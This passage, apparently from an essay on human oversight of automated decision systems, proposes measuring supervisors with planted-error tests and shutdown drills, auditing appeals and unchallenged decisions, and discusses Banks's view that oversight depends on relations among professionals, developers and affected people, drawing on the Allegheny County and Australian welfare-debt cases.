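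Better evidence would include how often supervisors catch errors and how often they override correct decisions, measured in tests with planted errors, and how long they take to stop the system in an unannounced drill. How often they disagree with the machine is a poor substitute, because constant agreement can mean that the machine is rarely wrong, although Green notes that some official guidance treats it as a sign that a decision is really automated. Regulators could instead set limits on measured results and withdraw permission when an organisation exceeds them, as under the railway waiver.

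An inspector could test whether anyone is really held responsible by checking how many appeals succeed, how long they take, and whether staff who overrule the machine are penalised for it. Because many people never appeal, the organisation should also investigate a random sample of unchallenged decisions. At their old pace, Australia's welfare officers could have investigated about 400 debts in a week. If a fifth of the debts were wrong, a random sample of that size would have included about 80 wrong ones.

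Even good figures for individual supervisors do not account for the people around them. Banks argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026) that oversight depends on how the professionals who use a system deal with one another, with its developers, and with the people it affects. Professionals sharpen their judgement by consulting colleagues, but may consult them less when a program gives a confident answer. Developers need to see how the work is really done, and users can tell them where the data are wrong.

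Banks's theory fits both public-sector cases, though Banks does not test whether better relations raise the share of errors caught. Allegheny County discussed the fault openly and let outsiders study it. In Australia, the lawyers' warning did not stop the scheme, and the Commission recommended consulting front-line staff and welfare groups before changing the system again. An auditor could check this directly by choosing a fault that a front-line officer has reported and finding out who received the report, how long they took to fix the fault, and whether they told the people affected.
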